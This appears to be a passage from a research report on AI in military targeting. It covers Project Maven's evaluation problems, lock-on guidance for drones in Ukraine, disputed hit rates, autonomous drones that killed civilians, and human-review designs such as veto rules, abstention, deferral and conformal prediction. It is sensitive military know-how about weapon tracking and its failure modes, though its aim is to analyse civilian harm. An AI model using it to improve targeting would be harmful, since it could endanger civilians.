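Because the rules changed in the same year, comparing all strikes before December 2017 with all strikes after it mixes the effect of the new rules with the effect of Maven. The strikes between the rule change and Maven's arrival would be a cleaner baseline, but they cover only a few months. Iraq and Syria can't serve as a comparison group because Maven arrived there in the same month.

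The missing information about which strikes used Maven is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a share *u* of the later strikes used it, and that those strikes killed *R* times as many civilians as they would have without it. If nothing else changed, then:

deaths per strike after ÷ deaths per strike before = 1 + *u* × (*R* − 1)

A 10% increase in deaths could mean that Maven doubled them in one strike out of ten, or that it raised them by 10% in every strike. Doubling them would be a strong reason to stop using Maven for those strikes. Without *u*, an analyst can't tell which happened, even if the rules and everything else had stayed the same.

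Chance could also explain a sizeable difference. If 20% of 50 earlier strikes and 30% of 150 later ones harmed civilians, the difference of 10 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Death counts vary even more, because one strike on a crowded house can kill many people while dozens of others harm nobody.

The death counts are disputed. US Africa Command has acknowledged six civilian deaths in Somalia, according to Guardian figures cited by Al Jazeera. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 since 2007, based on local reports. Much of its information on strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. If the reporting or the search for reports became more thorough over the years, recorded harm would have risen even if actual harm had not. Attributing strikes has also become harder as the Somali government has gained new foreign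 partners. Since August 2024, Airwars has used a separate category for strikes by unknown international forces.

Comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules, would be far more informative. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders used the software mainly for harder cases, such as moving vehicles in towns. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by comparing strikes on similar targets, if its records show what the software contributed to each strike.

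A note that a strike "used AI" wouldn't give investigators enough information. In Barisha, Maven's vision software reportedly made the first detection, while in Minab the Maven platform passed along an error that people had made years earlier. Investigators would need to know whether software found the target or only displayed it, what label and score appeared, and how long someone examined the evidence. They would also need a later judgement of who was killed. The public learned of Maven's involvement in Barisha almost seven years later, from a journalist's book.

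## Weapons that follow a target a person has chosen

Most of the misidentifications in the last section happened before anyone fired. In Ukraine, thousands of small attack drones now carry software that takes over later, once the pilot has chosen a target on a video screen. The drone then flies the last few hundred metres by itself, even if the radio link fails. Manufacturers call this lock-on, terminal guidance or last-mile targeting. It is probably the most widely used design between remote control and full autonomy. The American definition counts such a drone as semi-autonomous because a person selects the individual target.

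### From the pilot's mark to the impact

Many of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video often fails just before impact because jammers overpower the signal, or because hills, buildings or the curve of the Earth block it as the drone descends. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* ("Ukraine fights with drones that continue to the target alone") adds that a drone with a satellite link can lose it in a steep dive.

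Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. In that time, a car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour moves 20 to 30 metres.

With lock-on, the pilot finds the target on the screen and flips a switch. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares basic lock-on to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its system to CSIS, a red square appeared around a moving truck. One program then followed the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone. In a rival system, the pilot can still make small changes to the drone's path after lock-on, while the link holds.

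### Following one object and recognising a type

A recogniser needs many labelled pictures of tanks before it can find a tank, but basic tracking software needs only the patch of the image that the pilot marked. The software searches each new frame, usually near the target's predicted position, for the patch that most resembles the stored one. It can follow a concrete pump as easily as a rocket launcher because it doesn't have to classify either.

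Software that only follows a chosen target can't raise a false alarm, since it never proposes a target. If the pilot marks a school bus, the software will follow the school bus. Its errors are losing the target and drifting onto something else. The target looks larger as the weapon approaches. A truck that covers 12 by 4 pixels at 500 metres covers 60 by 20 at 100 metres, so the software has to keep updating its stored picture. If it updates the picture while a tree hides half the truck, it may start following the tree.

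Some developers add image recognition so that the weapon is less likely to lose its target. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his software recognises a target as it passes through shadows or treelines, where a lock on a set of pixels would fail. Recognition should make the lock more stable, but it also brings back some of a recogniser's errors. For example, the software can lock onto a different truck from the one the person chose.

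The two methods also have different weaknesses. In 2026, Russian forces painted vivid stripes on military vehicles. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said the vehicles no longer looked like a classifier's training images, but that retraining would soon make any particular paint job ineffective. Software that only follows the pilot's mark isn't trained on images of trucks, so the stripes can't cause this mismatch.

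The best-known failure after lock-on involves the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. The lock may have moved from the vehicle to the debris, but a steering fault or a late command from the operator could look the same in the footage.

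The Lancet's lock-on mode reportedly had several such glitches that winter. They appeared to have been fixed by March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of the American magazine's reporting, which put the feature's use at about a third of Lancet attacks. A glitch that makes a drone swerve into debris wastes the drone, and could kill bystanders if it happened beside a bus stop.

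### What the pilot's choice secures

The pilot decides which object the drone should hit, and can use information the drone doesn't have. A New York Times account in the AI Incident Database describes two Ukrainian soldiers, Lipa and Bober, looking for a building that sheltered Russian troops. Bober checked the imagery and then a digital map before agreeing that they had found it. Lipa released the drone, which lost its link on the way down and hit an outside wall. It was unclear whether the strike harmed anyone inside.

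The map check matters because the software can't replace it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the recognition software on Ukrainian drones could distinguish a tank from a person, but that nobody had found a way for it to distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

However, lock-on makes the pilot choose a target early, when the picture is poor. *Robot war is delayed*, a Ukrainian report by Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko from May 2025, quotes a manufacturer as saying that FPV cameras weren't good enough to recognise targets at 500 metres. Under manual control, the picture improves as the drone approaches, and the pilot can turn away on seeing a red cross or a child. If the link fails after lock-on, no person sees the sharpest images of the target, and the software doesn't check them for reasons to stop.

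The scene can also change. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Suppose that a passer-by enters the blast area once every five minutes on average, at random moments. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* seconds is

1 − exp(−*t* / 300)

That is about 6% for a lock at 500 metres and 21% for a lock at two kilometres, with 72 seconds of flight left. CSIS reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. A longer range lets the pilot lock on before jamming begins, but also lengthens the time when nobody may be able to react.

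Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. A pilot who has lost the link to the drone can't see that the target is wrong and can't stop the strike, even if a soldier raises his hands after lock-on. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, advertised this independence from the pilot in June 2025. Its advertisement, quoted by Kyiv Post, said the company's module guides the drone to strike "Alone. Without you".

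Like a locked drone, an artillery shell can't be recalled, and it is often less precise. But an ordinary shell flies to a fixed place, while a locked drone follows an object. If a truck turns off an empty road into a crowded market, a shell aimed at the road still lands there, but a drone locked onto the truck follows it into the market.

### Why units dropped lock-on, and why it spread anyway

Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, according to Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the developer Twist Robotics, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. Interest had collapsed by June. Sakharchuk blames a company that sold cheap kits without training. Units configured them badly, saw them fail and concluded that the guidance didn't work. Soldiers who had paid for such upgrades were reluctant to pay again.

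Better training wouldn't have fixed every problem. The manufacturer who complained about the cameras also told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that the software handled moving targets poorly, and that pilots often struggled to get a quadcopter close enough to lock on. The software worked better on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances. One anonymous pilot thought lock-on was weak against jamming but useful when terrain blocked the signal, and preferred to have it.

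Other complaints were about finding targets, not following them. Igor Raikov, a platoon commander, said Russian forces had learned to hide so well that only a person could identify and mark them. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the same brigade, told Euromaidan Press that trees could confuse the software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. He found the software most useful when a target was already burning. Having a pilot mark the target avoids the puddle error, but trees can still make the software lose track of it.

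Many units chose drones that trail a fibre-optic cable instead. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, and jammers can't block it. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that these drones had grown from about a fifth to 70% of those in use in the National Guard. They also preserve human control better than lock-on does, because the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment, as long as the cable holds.

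The cable limits the drone's range. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the manufacturer Vyriy, put that range at 10 to 20 kilometres and said guidance software was for longer flights. Lyuba Shipovich of the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was most effective at 40 to 120 kilometres, against fixed targets such as radars. There is less risk of hitting friendly troops that far behind the front.

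Lock-on has since become much more common. Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs, reported in 2026 that widespread adoption of lock-on had largely solved the jamming problem. That summer, in *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use for striking targets and set the goal of equipping every drone at the front with such technology. The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on each target. Its count includes systems other than lock-on and doesn't show how many drones carry each system or how many strikes depend on one.

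### Hit rates, and who reports them

The most impressive figures come largely from manufacturers. Azhnyuk told Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results from one brigade, his products had raised the hit rate from 20% to 80%. CSIS reports a similar improvement based on its interviews. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites two results for The Fourth Law's module from the French newspaper Le Monde, one from a unit's first trial and one from combat.

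| Origin of the figure | Hit rate without the software | Hit rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with officials and manufacturers (CSIS) | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Manufacturer's claim about one brigade (Kyiv Independent) | 20% | 80% |
| One unit's first trial (Velhan) | – | 10 of 10 |
| Another brigade's first combat strikes (Velhan) | – | About half of 20 |

The combat result is the lowest of the four, but the trial and combat samples are both small, so chance could have greatly affected either result. The 95% confidence intervals are 69% to 100% for the trial and 27% to 73% for the combat strikes, so the true rate could be about 70% in both.

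CSIS also reports that units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may restate the hit-rate figures, since a unit needs an average of 1.3 drones per hit at a hit rate of 75% and just over eight at 12%.

The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. If a brigade launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on and 32 of those hit, the hit rate is 80% per lock but 32% per launch. A manufacturer has a clear reason to quote the rate per lock, while a commander deciding how many drones to buy needs the rate per launch. Azhnyuk doesn't specify which he means. Pilots might also use lock-on mainly for clearly visible targets, which would raise its hit rate even if the software made no difference.

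These figures measure whether a drone reached the object the pilot marked, not whether that object was correctly identified. A drone that strikes a baker's van counts as a hit if the pilot marked the van.

Even large amounts of combat footage have the same limitation. Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, nearly 240,000 of them on people, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment, so they have a strong incentive to film successes. The total excludes misses and doesn't distinguish hits made using lock-on from those flown manually, and a video of a burning vehicle may not show who was in it.

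Footage is also most likely to be missing when the link fails, which is when lock-on matters most. The pilot no longer receives the drone's video, so someone else has to record the end of the attack. A second drone recorded Lipa's drone striking the building. The footage in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* came from Russian forces, who had intercepted the drone's video.

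Interviews add information about failures, but they have their own biases. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. The makers of one guidance system told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that rivals' unfinished products had damaged the whole market's reputation, which may be true but also serves their interests. Soldiers have less commercial interest, though each knows mainly the systems their own unit has tried. Their complaints also go out of date quickly, since one developer was releasing new software every few weeks.

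### From following a target to finding one

Developers are adding functions that help the pilot choose a target, or that find the target again after the software loses it. Each function moves part of the target selection from the pilot to the machine.

| Added function | What the software decides | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the mark | Which nearby object the pilot meant | Roughly where the target is |
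| Suggesting targets | Which objects to put boxes around | Which object to attack |
| Finding a target again | Whether an object is the one the person chose | Which object to look for |
| Searching an area | Which object to attack | Where to search and for what |

In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex describes the first of these functions. His system is trained to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he tries to mark a car from two or three kilometres away, the system moves the mark onto the car, correcting for a shaky hand. But if an ambulance is parked beside the car, the software may have to determine which of the two he meant.

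In strike videos from Ukraine's Azov corps, software draws green boxes around possible targets, according to the German newspaper Bild, as cited in OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025). The pilot still chooses the target, but may overlook those the software hasn't marked, as people did in the cueing experiments. The pilot also has to fly the drone, and may have only seconds to look.

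The quality of the suggestions is hard to establish. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* cites an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces who said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that skilled pilots could see. In the same article, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems claimed that its model identifies Russian targets with more than 80% certainty. The percentages above the vehicles in his demonstration appear to have been confidence scores, which can be high even when the labels are wrong.

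Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that its own software detects 70% of the enemy equipment in video streams. This figure is for a system that analyses video from many sources, not for the recognisers on attack drones, and the ministry gives no false-alarm rate.

In a test in western Ukraine, a reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car, the practice target, from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which had to find the car again. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone strayed for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself and found the car without its operators intervening, Kyiv Independent reports. In a war, the car could have left by then and a similar one could have parked nearby. Although a person would have chosen the original car, the software would determine whether it had found the same one.

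In the last row of the table, the person no longer chooses an object. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report, described an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it starts searching by itself. He warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. A weapon that searches like this is autonomous under the American definition.

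Such weapons have reportedly killed people. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who told New Scientist about a single test, carried out about two years earlier. The manufacturer said that ten drones were sent towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers.

Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, gives more detailed evidence about a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian officials and drone experts said that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its own target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The officials based this account partly on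 code they recovered from the drone's computer. Investigators also found no antennas on the drones they examined, so nobody could have called this one off when Bubynets started to run.

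## Dividing the judgement between machine and person

An army that wants a person to make the final decision can require approval before each attack, or let the weapon attack unless someone vetoes it. It can also set the recogniser to give no label in doubtful cases, or have the analyst judge the picture before seeing the machine's label. The same recogniser and analyst can make very different mistakes under these arrangements.

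### Approval, veto and the time allowed

As noted in the first section, if the reviewer doesn't respond, a weapon that needs approval doesn't attack, but one that a person can only veto does. A reviewer who always answers in time gets the same result under either rule, so the rules differ only for flagged targets the reviewer doesn't get to in time.

Let *p* be the share of flags on which the reviewer decides before time runs out, and *w*, as before, the share of false flags accepted. The chance that a false flag leads to an attack is then:

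- with approval: *p* × *w*
- with a veto: (1 − *p*) + *p* × *w*

The gap between the two is 1 − *p*, however good the reviewer is. In the earlier example, the recogniser flagged 495 civilian vehicles and 90 military ones, and a careful reviewer judged 90% of each group correctly. Suppose this reviewer takes an average of 20 seconds per decision and finishes a share 1 − exp(−*t* / 20) of decisions within *t* seconds.

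| Time allowed | Decisions finished | Civilian vehicles attacked (approval / veto) | Military vehicles attacked (approval / veto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 39% | 19 / 320 | 32 / 86 |
| 20 seconds | 63% | 31 / 213 | 51 / 84 |
| 60 seconds | 95% | 47 / 72 | 77 / 81 |
| No limit | 100% | 50 / 50 | 81 / 81 |

With a 10-second window, the system destroys 54 more military vehicles and 300 more civilian ones under veto than under approval. The real figures could be worse, because the example assumes that people judge equally well when rushed. Flags can also arrive together. If four arrive at once and the window is 20 seconds, the reviewer has about five seconds for each and finishes only 22% of the decisions.

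A ship that needs an officer's approval to fire may not shoot down a real missile in time if the officer is distracted. This is the main argument for letting defensive weapons fire unless a person vetoes the shot. Approval is also no safeguard if the person gives it out of habit. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado launched the missile themselves, after training that had taught them to trust the system.

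*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the US Army's management of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's management of Aegis as biased towards the human. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their training, doctrine and procedures. Requiring a person's approval therefore doesn't guarantee much scrutiny by itself.

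### Letting the recogniser refuse

A reviewer who approves or vetoes the recogniser's flags is supposed to look at every one. Abstention reduces that work because the recogniser labels the pictures it scores with high confidence and passes the rest to a person. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the standard rule for when to abstain.

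Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, an abstention costs *d* and a correct label costs nothing. If the most likely label has probability *p*, giving that label costs 1 − *p* on average. The recogniser should therefore answer only if 1 − *p* is no more than *d*, or:

label only if *p* ≥ 1 − *d*

*Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) states the same rule with *d* between 0 and 0.5. With two classes, a higher *d* would make abstention pointless, because random guessing has an expected loss of only 0.5.

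If *d* is 0.1, one error is as bad as ten abstentions, and the recogniser labels an image only when *p* is at least 0.90. The truck from the first section, with a score of 0.82, would go to a person, because the expected loss is 0.18 for labelling it and 0.10 for abstaining. The recogniser would label a truck with a score of 0.95.

Some mistakes can count as worse than others. If calling a bus a rocket launcher is ten times as bad as other errors, the recogniser should label a picture "launcher" only at a probability of 0.99 or above. According to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), developers who can't put a number on *d* can instead fix the coverage (the share of pictures that the recogniser labels) and minimise the errors, or fix an error rate and maximise the coverage.

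*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured this trade-off on 10,000 small everyday photographs. The network classified 92.9% of them correctly when it had to answer every time. With an abstention rule designed to keep errors below 5%, it answered on 84.8% of the photographs and was wrong on 2.05% of those.

With this rule, the network makes about 174 errors in 8,482 answers. A person would have to examine the other 1,518 photographs, about 984 of which the network would have got right. An ideal rule would have passed a person only the 708 photographs that the network got wrong.

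In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace such shortfalls to several causes, including ambiguous pictures and confidence scores that rank hard pictures above easy ones. They find that recalibrating the scores helps little, because it rarely changes their order. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, which treats the score as a true probability.

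Abstention also can't help if the person has no more information than the recogniser. A well-calibrated recogniser would give each of the 100 identical-looking trucks in the earlier example a 0.70 chance of being civilian and, with *d* at 0.1, abstain on all of them. An analyst who sees only the same pictures can't tell which are civilian either.

Confident errors are the more dangerous failure. Nobody reviews the 174 wrong answers in Gogulapati's test, because the network classified those images when it should have rejected them. In the US Army's Ivy Sting 2 exercise, a person also checked high-confidence detections, which avoids this problem but gives up much of the saving in labour.

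Checking that a threshold is safe also takes many labelled pictures. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a developer who has fixed one threshold in advance needs 299 accepted pictures with no mistakes. Collecting that many verified pictures of a vehicle the enemy has just introduced could take a long time.

### Sending the case to the better judge

Chow's rule is based on the machine's uncertainty and doesn't account for whether the person would do better. Learned deferral estimates how likely the machine and the person each are to be right, and sends each case to whichever is more likely.

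| Picture | Machine's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Chow's rule (*d* = 0.1) | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a truck | 82% | 95% | Person | Person |
| Truck in haze | 70% | 60% | Person | Machine |

Sending the hazy picture to the person raises the chance of an error from 30% to 40%. Deferral avoids that if its estimates are correct. *Learning To Help* (2024) derives a deferral rule that picks whichever of two classifiers has the lower expected loss. Both classifiers are machines, so the paper illustrates the logic of deferral but doesn't show how well an analyst would perform. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that one of its deferral rules is equivalent to a form of Chow's rule.

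To estimate a person's accuracy, developers need records of how people labelled pictures whose true labels are known. Those records can become outdated when an experienced analyst leaves or a night shift gets tired. Deferral also changes the analyst's work, since someone who receives only the pictures that are hard for the machine may judge them differently than they would in a mixed set like the one in the records.

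The machine identifies the truck in haze more reliably than the person does, but it still has a 30% chance of being wrong. A deferral rule for weapons would therefore need a third option besides relying on the machine or the person, which is to leave the truck alone until someone has a better view.

### A list of labels with a guarantee

The recogniser can also give the analyst a short list instead of a single label. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists so that they contain the true label at a stated rate. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the guarantee as

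P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

For 90% coverage, α is 0.1. In a simple version, the developer runs the recogniser on 99 labelled pictures that it hasn't trained on and records the score it gives each picture's correct label. The tenth-lowest of these 99 scores becomes the threshold, and the software then lists every label that scores at least that much. If the threshold is 0.10, and the truck scores 0.82 for truck, 0.11 for tank and 0.07 for bus, the software lists "truck or tank".

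The guarantee holds because a new picture's true label is equally likely to take any place in the ranking with the other 99, so its score falls below the tenth-lowest only one time in ten. (Coverage here means how often the set contains the truth, whereas for abstention it means how often the recogniser answers.)

A list of possible labels can show a reviewer what to check. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applied the method to aerial pictures of civil emergencies. A picture of an obvious fire received the single label "fire", while a picture of a road accident in light that resembled fire received both "fire" and "traffic collision".

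But the guarantee holds only on average over all pictures. In Mehrtens and colleagues' tests on skin images, the sets met the guarantee overall but contained the true label less often than promised for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often for ordinary moles. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that software can reach 90% coverage by always including the right label for familiar classes and always leaving it out for unfamiliar ones. Such a guarantee would not protect the drivers of unfamiliar vehicles such as concrete pumps.

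The lists can also be useless. With only two classes, a recogniser can achieve 90% coverage by listing both "civilian" and "military" nine times out of ten. Acting only on lists with a single label doesn't solve this, because the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to those lists separately.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested whether conformal prediction sets help people label images. Their 600 online participants labelled everyday photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Some saw conformal sets, some saw the network's top answer or top ten answers with scores, and some had no help. On unaltered photographs, people with the sets were no more accurate than those with the other displays, and sometimes less accurate. On photographs that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial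 snow or frost, the sets gave some advantage.

The sets also grew very long on hard, degraded photographs, averaging 30 labels in one group of test pictures and 91 in another. A recogniser with only 20 vehicle types might list all of them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the sets' value for human decisions as still unclear, because coverage has no straightforward connection to the decision maker's goals. An officer who sees "launcher or concrete pump, 90%" doesn't know how likely each one is.

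### Why a new front undermines all three

Abstention, deferral and conformal prediction all depend on new images resembling those used to set them up. In the Air Force test described earlier, a recogniser reported 90% confidence on data where it was right about 25% of the time. If it gave every answer a score of 0.90, Chow's rule with *d* at 0.1 would have accepted all of them. A deferral rule that relied on that score would have sent no cases to an analyst whose estimated accuracy was below 90%.

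*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows the same problem in classifiers that can abstain, using distorted photographs and tissue images from a different hospital system than the training images. As the test images differed more from the training images, the classifiers fell further behind an ideal ranking and became "over-confidently wrong".

Mehrtens and colleagues found that the coverage of conformal prediction fell below the promised level on tissue images from clinics that hadn't supplied training images. Coverage also fell short when they changed only the proportions of the classes. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 95% of civilian vehicles and 45% of military ones. If 10% of vehicles are military, overall coverage is 90%. At a front where half are military, it falls to 70%, even though each type of vehicle looks the same as before.

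Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee. An army could do the same with images from a new front, but someone would have to verify what each vehicle was, and the weather might change before they finished, which could break the guarantee again.

Developers can add a separate check that rejects pictures unlike the training data, even when the confidence score is high. Gogulapati tested a simple version that measured how far a picture's internal features lay from the average for its predicted class. It was worse than the ordinary confidence scores at finding errors. But all the photographs came from the same familiar collection, so the test can't show whether the check would work on unfamiliar pictures, where an army would need it most.

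### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another way to protect the person's judgement is to ask for it first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 150 people in an online experiment about mock criminal cases. Participants read witness testimony and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half gave their judgement before seeing an AI assessment, and half gave it afterwards. In the last of three cases, the AI contradicted the testimony.

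In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the wrong assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their judgement, and only 43.2% of their decisions were right. At the same step, 34.2% of the other group's decisions were right, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. After seeing the advice, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where it was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

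In the first experiment, only ten of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the machine's wrong assessment, and 32 chose "medium". The advice mostly made people unsure. An analyst in the same position might change "bus" to "possible launcher", which could be enough to keep the vehicle on a target list.

These participants were lay people reading testimony, not analysts studying images. But people in the drone and aircraft experiments also gave their own answer first, and many still switched when the machine disagreed. So asking for a first answer gives little protection if the person can freely change it afterwards.

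In the running example, letting the reviewer freely change answers after seeing the machine's flags can nearly double the number of civilian vehicles approved. Suppose that the careful reviewer judges all 585 flagged vehicles without seeing the flags, and approves 50 civilian and 81 military ones. The reviewer then learns that the machine flagged them all. If the reviewer abandons correct answers as often as the West Point cadets did, roughly one time in ten, another 45 civilian vehicles are approved. If the reviewer also corrects about half of the wrong rejections, as the cadets did, four or five more military vehicles are approved.

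Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI as a second opinion that warns of possible human errors, and having an outside auditor or committee settle disagreements. For targeting, the analyst's first answer would have to stay on the record, so that the auditor or committee could see that the analyst had identified a bus before the AI classified it as a launcher.

The procedure also works only if the analyst can't guess the machine's answer. An analyst who sees only flagged vehicles knows the machine flagged each one. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged vehicles would hide this, but at 20 seconds a picture it would double the review time from 3.25 hours to 6.5.

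### When a pair beats the better of the two

Whether any of these arrangements is worthwhile depends on what the army compares it with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples.

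| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

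In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how most armies describe their use of target recognition. The accuracy reported for Project Maven in 2024 was lower than the analysts', which would put Maven and its analysts in the group where pairs gained. If recognisers become better than analysts at naming vehicles, the same arrangement could start to lower accuracy. An army might still want a person to decide, for legal and moral reasons or because the person has information the recogniser lacks, but it couldn't assume that this makes the labels more accurate.

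The same researchers' update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. AI agents did most of the searching and coding. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone.

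Dividing the work between person and machine may produce better results than having both make the same decision. In the 2026 data, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results, though this finding is exploratory and doesn't establish a cause. In the earlier collection, only three experiments assigned the parts in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss. A targeting team could try this by having the recogniser find and name vehicles while the analyst establishes whose they are.

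Both analyses pool very different tasks, and the participants in the 2024 collection included doctors, students and paid online workers. Both analyses also measure overall performance, but a person and machine together could make slightly more errors than the machine alone and still kill fewer civilians if the person catches the worst errors.

### Errors that people keep

Most of these designs treat the person as a separate source of judgement, but people can learn a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), students and online participants classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. Some had help from a simulated AI that was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on all ten with 40% dark cells.

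In their second experiment, with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% for those without it. After the researchers removed the AI, the people who had used it still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for the others. They also leaned further in the AI's direction on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

In a third experiment, one group did the task alone first and misclassified only 7% of the difficult samples. Their error rate rose to 37% when they then worked with the AI, so practising without help didn't protect them. The group that started with the AI had an error rate of 37% with it and 33% when they later worked alone. About 81% of the participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

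A warning can reduce the effect. In a follow-up with new participants, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told a second that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. While using the AI, the first group misclassified 13% of the difficult samples, the second 20% and the third 29%. After the researchers removed the AI, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, but the differences between groups in this phase weren't statistically significant. In a later experiment, people given a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people working without it.

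Both studies come from the same two researchers. They use a task that takes minutes to learn, so they can't show how many of a recogniser's errors an experienced image analyst would pick up over months. If analysts do pick up these errors, they become less useful as a check on the recogniser, even when they judge first or work with the software switched off. An army that audits its recogniser by asking regular users to label a sample unaided could then mistake shared errors for correct identifications. It would learn more by giving some of the sample to analysts who have never used that recogniser.

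## Machine vetoes and limits on targets, place and time

In most of the designs described so far, a machine proposes or follows a target and a person decides whether to attack it. Some researchers would instead have people choose the target and allow software only to stop the attack. Other proposals restrict what a weapon may attack, and where and for how long it may operate, so that the remaining mistakes endanger fewer civilians.

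### Weapons that can refuse a strike

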